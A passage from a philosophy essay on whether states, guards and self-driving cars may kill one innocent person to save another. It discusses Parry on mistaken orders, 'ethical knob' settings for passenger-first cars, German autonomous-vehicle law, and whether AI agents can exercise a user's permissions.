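Parry's *Authority and Harm* gives a more exact account of why a mistaken order might bind. Parry relies on Raz's view that a person has authority over someone who would act better by following that person's orders than by relying on their own judgement. An investor with a good adviser should usually follow the advice, even though some of it will cost him a hundred dollars, because he could detect the bad advice only by redoing the analysis, which the adviser does better. But if the adviser tells him to burn ten dollars, he should ignore the advice, even though the loss is smaller, because he can see at once that it is a mistake.

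Parry applies the same reasoning to killing. After a volcanic eruption, a government tells its citizens where to dig trenches to divert lava from crowded areas. Suppose one trench will kill innocent people and save too few others to justify their deaths. If the citizens could not have detected this without the government's overview, they should still dig, because following such orders saves more lives over time than relying on their own judgement. The government's command can therefore justify killing people who are not liable, even when killing them is not the lesser evil.

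This could apply to a fighter pilot, who cannot tell from the cockpit what the minister knows about the hijackers or where other aircraft are. But the minister's authority would then depend on having better information than the pilots or coordinating the response better, and the German court heard that ministers would often be relying on suspicion. The idea is much less plausible for the guard at the well, who can see exactly what will happen and has nobody to coordinate with. If he may not kill the passer-by without an order, he can work that out as well as the state can. He might be unsure whether to believe Thomson or Otsuka, but governments have no special expertise in settling that disagreement.

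Parry thinks that even when an order justifies a killing, it justifies only the people who received it. The victims may fight back, and others may help them. If a legitimate state mistakenly orders its soldiers to annex part of a neighbouring country, the soldiers may be justified in obeying, but their neighbours don't have to surrender. An innocent suspect, by contrast, must submit to arrest because the order is addressed to him as well as to the police.

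A state could also order the passer-by not to resist the guard, but it is very doubtful that the order would bind her. Even Thomas Hobbes, who gave rulers almost unlimited authority, thought that people could not give up the right to defend their lives. *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* (2014), a blog post based on a longer paper, goes further and argues that people may kill officials of a democracy, acting in their official role, under the same conditions as they may kill civilians. On that view, the passer-by may shoot a state guard whenever she may shoot a private one.

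### One life against one

At best, the arguments about mistaken orders show that the guard may obey an order that the state should not have given. To justify giving such an order, the state would still have to explain why it favours the client over the passer-by when it owes them equal respect.

The state cannot appeal to the number of lives or to anyone's responsibility, because one person will die either way and both are innocent. It also could not defend the client's guard as carrying out a general rule that benefits everyone if each citizen were as likely to fall into a well as to be standing at the bottom of one. A rule allowing state guards to shoot people who fall would then replace one risk of death with an equal risk, and it would increase the risk slightly if guards sometimes shot people who were going to miss.

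The same argument is stronger for the airliner. If a shoot-down law saved many more people than it killed, most citizens might be safer with it, even though they sometimes fly. The German court's rejection of actual consent does not refute this argument, which depends on what people would have reason to accept. Passengers could still object that making them slightly safer beforehand does not entitle the state to kill them. But the state could at least offer them that added safety in return, while it has nothing to offer the passer-by.

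Another way to respect both people equally would be to choose between them by lot. Thorburn says that a captain who has to sacrifice some passengers to save the rest must select them fairly, and cites the American case *United States v. Holmes* (1842). After a shipwreck, sailors had thrown passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and the judge thought that the people aboard should have drawn lots. Drawing lots is fair when everyone will drown unless someone goes overboard. At the well, however, a coin toss would half the time lead a state official to kill an innocent passer-by without reducing the number of deaths.

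The client could object that holding fire isn't neutral either, because the guard has a ray gun and the client will die if the guard does nothing. The state's best answer is that its duty to protect people does not permit every means of protecting them, as the German court said about people on the ground. Anyone who, like Davis, gives no weight to the difference between killing and letting die may still prefer a coin toss, but that would not allow the guard to put his client first.

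States do protect some people more than others. They give presidents bodyguards and send more police to places with more crime, and they can justify this to everyone else by pointing to the greater danger. In *Policing and public office*, Thorburn (2020) argues that police powers are compatible with equality before the law, but concedes that they are dangerously close to the privileges some people held under the old European monarchies. The risk is greatest when a special power lets an official treat one citizen's life as worth less than another's. The greater danger to a president justifies posting more guards, but it doesn't justify letting them count the passer-by's life for less.

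None of this requires the state to punish a client who fires the ray gun. The state could accept that people may save their own lives, and treat a passer-by who shot back the same way. It would then leave both citizens free to defend themselves, without sending an official to kill one on the other's behalf.

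## A self-driving car that puts its passenger first

People who are permitted to save their own lives might also want machines to do it for them. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a mountain road when a gust blows a cyclist into its path. The car swerves and is about to go over a cliff, which will kill the passenger. It can save him only by steering back into its lane, where it will hit and kill the cyclist. Neither of them has done anything wrong. The passenger has no time to take over, and somebody set the car months ago to put its passenger first.

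The natural defence of this setting is that the car may do for the passenger whatever he could permissibly do at the wheel.

### What a driver could do

Whether a driver may steer into the cyclist is less clear than whether the client in the well may fire the ray gun. The passer-by would crush the client, but the cyclist will not touch the passenger. The passenger will die in the fall unless the car goes where the cyclist is lying. On the basic version of Quong's test, hitting her does not use her, because the passenger would be safe if she were not there. But Quong also counts using the space a person has a right to occupy as using that person, which may protect the cyclist. She has a right to be on the road, though perhaps not to lie in the middle of a lane.

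From the cyclist's point of view, the car is the threat. If a careful motorist is liable when his car skids, the passenger may be the one who is liable here, since he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might kill someone. The cyclist chose to travel too, but a bicycle puts other people in much less danger. If a driver may not steer into her, the car may not do so on its passenger's behalf. Defending a car that puts its passenger first therefore requires something like Quong's view, and a generous reading of it.

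### The car as a moral proxy

Millar (2015) argues in *Technology as Moral Proxy* that a car can stand in for the person inside it. In his example, Steve's car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar thinks the car acts as a proxy for whoever decided how it would respond. If engineers set it to always protect Steve, it acts for their company, even if Steve believes he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar compares Steve to a patient with an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. He thinks patients should control such devices, and that Steve should choose the car's setting because his life is at risk.

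The risk to the child weakens the medical comparison, since a patient who switches off a defibrillator endangers only himself. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. A rule that forced Steve's car to protect him would be paternalistic, because it would stop him from giving up his life for a child. A rule that stopped his car from killing the child might be wrong for another reason, but Steve could not complain of paternalism unless he was already entitled to make that choice. Millar himself accepts some limits on buyers' choices. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, he would let them choose an "ethics package" for their cars but thinks it absurd to allow one that swerves only to avoid males.

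In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) give a legal analysis of the idea, imagining a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In egoistic mode, the car always sacrifices other people rather than its passenger. Their case for letting the passenger choose rests on the defence of necessity, which many legal systems give to people who harm someone to escape a serious danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save himself may have this defence, but a programmer who makes the same choice on his behalf may not, because the programmer is in no danger. This is very close to the moral difference between the client in the well and a stranger at the rim. If the passenger turns the knob himself, Contissa and colleagues think the defence may cover him, although he might still have to pay damages.

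The defence may be only an excuse, however, and an excuse is a poor basis for programming a car. A German ethics commission that advised the transport minister in 2017 took the view that a driver who killed one person to save another would act unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. It added that courts make such judgments afterwards and in light of special circumstances, so programmers cannot readily turn them into general rules. A driver who swerves in terror has an excuse, but a car feels no terror, and its owner felt none when he chose the egoistic setting. To justify the setting, its defenders need to show that the driver would have acted permissibly, not merely that nobody would have punished him.

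### How selfish a setting can be

Real cars would rarely have to choose between two certain deaths, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous range of settings. If the passenger gives his own life a weight of x, anyone else's life has a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability that the person will die and chooses the option with the smaller result.

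Suppose x is 0.6, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70 per cent, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight, though an impartial car would still swerve.

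On the mountain road, either choice means certain death for one person, so any setting above 0.5 kills the cyclist. How far the setting is above 0.5 matters only when the risks are unequal. The fivefold weight that Bazargan-Forward gave the drowning swimmer corresponds to an x of about 0.83. A car with that setting would choose certain death for a cyclist over any risk of death above 20 per cent for its passenger. Bazargan-Forward meant that weight for choosing whom to save, not whom to kill. At 0.99, the car would kill the cyclist to avoid a 2 per cent risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and think a manufacturer should be liable if its knob permits an illegal choice.

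### One choice or a hundred thousand

An obvious objection to the proxy argument is that a manufacturer that programs its cars to put passengers first is setting a policy, and that people cannot justify a policy as self-preservation. The policy covers everyone the cars will ever meet, whereas the driver on the mountain road makes one decision about one cyclist.

Thoma shows that the change of perspective can alter what a car ought to do. Suppose staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100,000 such incidents, we would expect 300 deaths if the cars always stayed in lane and 200 if they always changed lanes. Someone deciding for all the cars should have them change lanes. Thoma therefore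 thinks we must settle whether a car acts for its user or for those who control many cars, such as designers and regulators.

Her example concerns attitudes to risk, but partiality raises a similar problem. A car with a setting of 0.6 goes straight when the risks are 50 and 70 per cent. In a thousand such incidents, cars with this setting would kill about 700 people, while impartial cars would kill about 500. Each passenger could say that he was only protecting himself, but the manufacturer could not, because it was not at risk.

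The objection is weaker against an owner who sets only his own car. People may plan their self-defence, and a client who is permitted to fire a ray gun keeps that permission even if he decided the day before to use it. But planning also gives the owner other ways to avoid the danger, such as having the car slow down in high winds or take another road. If he could easily have done so, it is harder for him to claim that he had to kill the cyclist.

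Letting owners choose their own settings may also leave them worse off. Thoma reports an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that everyone might choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer everyone's car to be more altruistic. Making a more altruistic setting compulsory would then serve their own interests. This is a good argument for people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes cyclists. People who never travel by car have even more reason to want the rule, because selfish settings put them at greater risk and give them nothing in return.

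Defenders of passenger-first cars can reply that if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, and people refuse to ride in impartial ones, a rule requiring impartiality might cause more deaths than it prevents. The classic evidence for this worry comes from three online surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues ran in June 2015, which Contissa and colleagues summarise. Most participants approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted other people to use them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law imposing the impartial kind. They were answering hypothetical questions about a product that hardly anyone had used, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would refuse to ride in today. In the later Moral Machine experiment, which gathered answers from more than two million people, most would have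 a car save five people rather than one, but that finding does not help with a choice between one passenger and one cyclist.

Even if the worry is correct, it justifies selling selfish cars only as a lesser evil. It does not show that a passenger's life may count for more because the car is his.

### What German law requires

German law does not allow a self-driving car to put its passenger first. After a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would give priority to the people inside them, the government added a provision that became known as the "Mercedes rule". It is part of a decree on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under the rule as issued, if a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it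 must not rank protecting those people below protecting its occupants.

The decree supplements a 2021 act, which requires autonomous cars to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains similar rules on personal characteristics and passengers for fully automated vehicles that operate in defined areas, on fixed routes or in car parks.

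These rules forbid the passenger-first setting but don't settle what the car should do on the mountain road. Giving both lives equal weight leaves a tie, which Contissa and colleagues suggest an impartial car could break at random or by a standing presumption in favour of one side. A presumption in favour of passengers would be hard to reconcile with the German rule, but a random choice or a presumption in favour of the cyclist would seem to satisfy it.

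The ethics commission's report points towards sparing the cyclist. The commission held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The cyclist is part of the traffic, but nearly all the danger comes from the car. But the commission also held that nobody may be required to sacrifice himself for others, and the passenger could fairly cite this against being driven over the edge. The commission's members could not agree on a single explanation of their rules, and parliament did not enact their general ban on setting victims off against one another.

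### Delegating without a new entitlement

Recent work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users, generalises the proxy argument. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to send an authorised AI agent to use it for them. The agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises the user's. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, and to a web browser, which users may choose for themselves. One co-author, Lazar, had earlier argued that citizens can share their permissions with those who fight for them.

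The paper is about access to online content, not the use of force. A subscriber has a claim against a newspaper's website, which has agreed to serve him and may not simply turn him away. To extend the paper's principle to the cyclist, someone would first have to show that the passenger has a similar claim to delegate. But the passenger has at most a permission to try to save himself, and the cyclist has agreed to nothing and may defend herself if she can.

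One would also have to show that somebody else can exercise this permission. Many permissions don't work that way. A student cannot send someone else to sit her exam, and a licensed driver cannot lend her licence to a friend. Pattison and colleagues give reasons to think online access is different, such as that an AI agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, is not a customer the website might otherwise have had. No similar reason applies to killing a cyclist. They also accept that websites may restrict agents to protect safety or other people's privacy, and to prevent conduct that would be unlawful if the user did it. So even online, a user's authorisation does not settle what an agent may do to third parties.

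### Promising, accepting a role and refusing

The human guard needed vesting because he was a second person, who had to answer for firing. The car is probably not a second agent in this sense. Thoma assumes that cars of this kind lack the agency needed for moral responsibility. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that even sophisticated AI agents are fundamentally software, and that the law should not treat them directly as human agents. If the car is a tool, then like the ray gun it needs no permission of its own, and what matters is who is using it. The case resembles the client firing if the passenger chose the setting, and a stranger firing from the rim if the manufacturer did. A taxi passenger who has never seen the settings has not authorised anything.

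Vesting would be difficult in any case because it requires an agreement, as does the legal relationship of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which an agent must agree to act for the principal. A car could display the words "I promise to protect you", but a promise normally comes from someone who can be blamed for breaking it. If the car broke this one, the passenger would complain to the company. The company could openly agree with each buyer to put that buyer first. It would then be relying on vesting just as a human guard does, and would face the same difficulty in extending it to killing.

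A car can fill a protector's role without having accepted it, just as a lock can do a doorkeeper's job. That may be enough for role morality, which depends on whether a practice is justified rather than on how its members feel about it. But the best reason for letting guards favor the people they protect was that someone who stops to weigh lives in an emergency will be too slow. Programmers can weigh them months beforehand, and a car that compares risks in milliseconds doesn't need a simple rule to put its passenger first.

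The biggest difference between the car and the guard is that the guard can refuse at the last moment. Even if he has promised to fire, he can look at the person falling towards his client and find that he is unwilling to do it. Engineers can program a car to reject an instruction, but they decide on that refusal in advance. Nobody on the mountain road is in the guard's position, so any refusal has to come earlier, from the people who decide which settings to sell. Selling the egoistic setting is like throwing the ray gun down to the client, and anyone who doubts that the guard may do that should also doubt that a manufacturer may sell the setting.

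A guard can sometimes also take on part of the danger himself, as the agent on the ledge could by pushing the passer-by clear. The car has no life to risk, so it should go over the cliff if it is empty, but when it has a passenger, protecting the cyclist means putting the passenger in danger.
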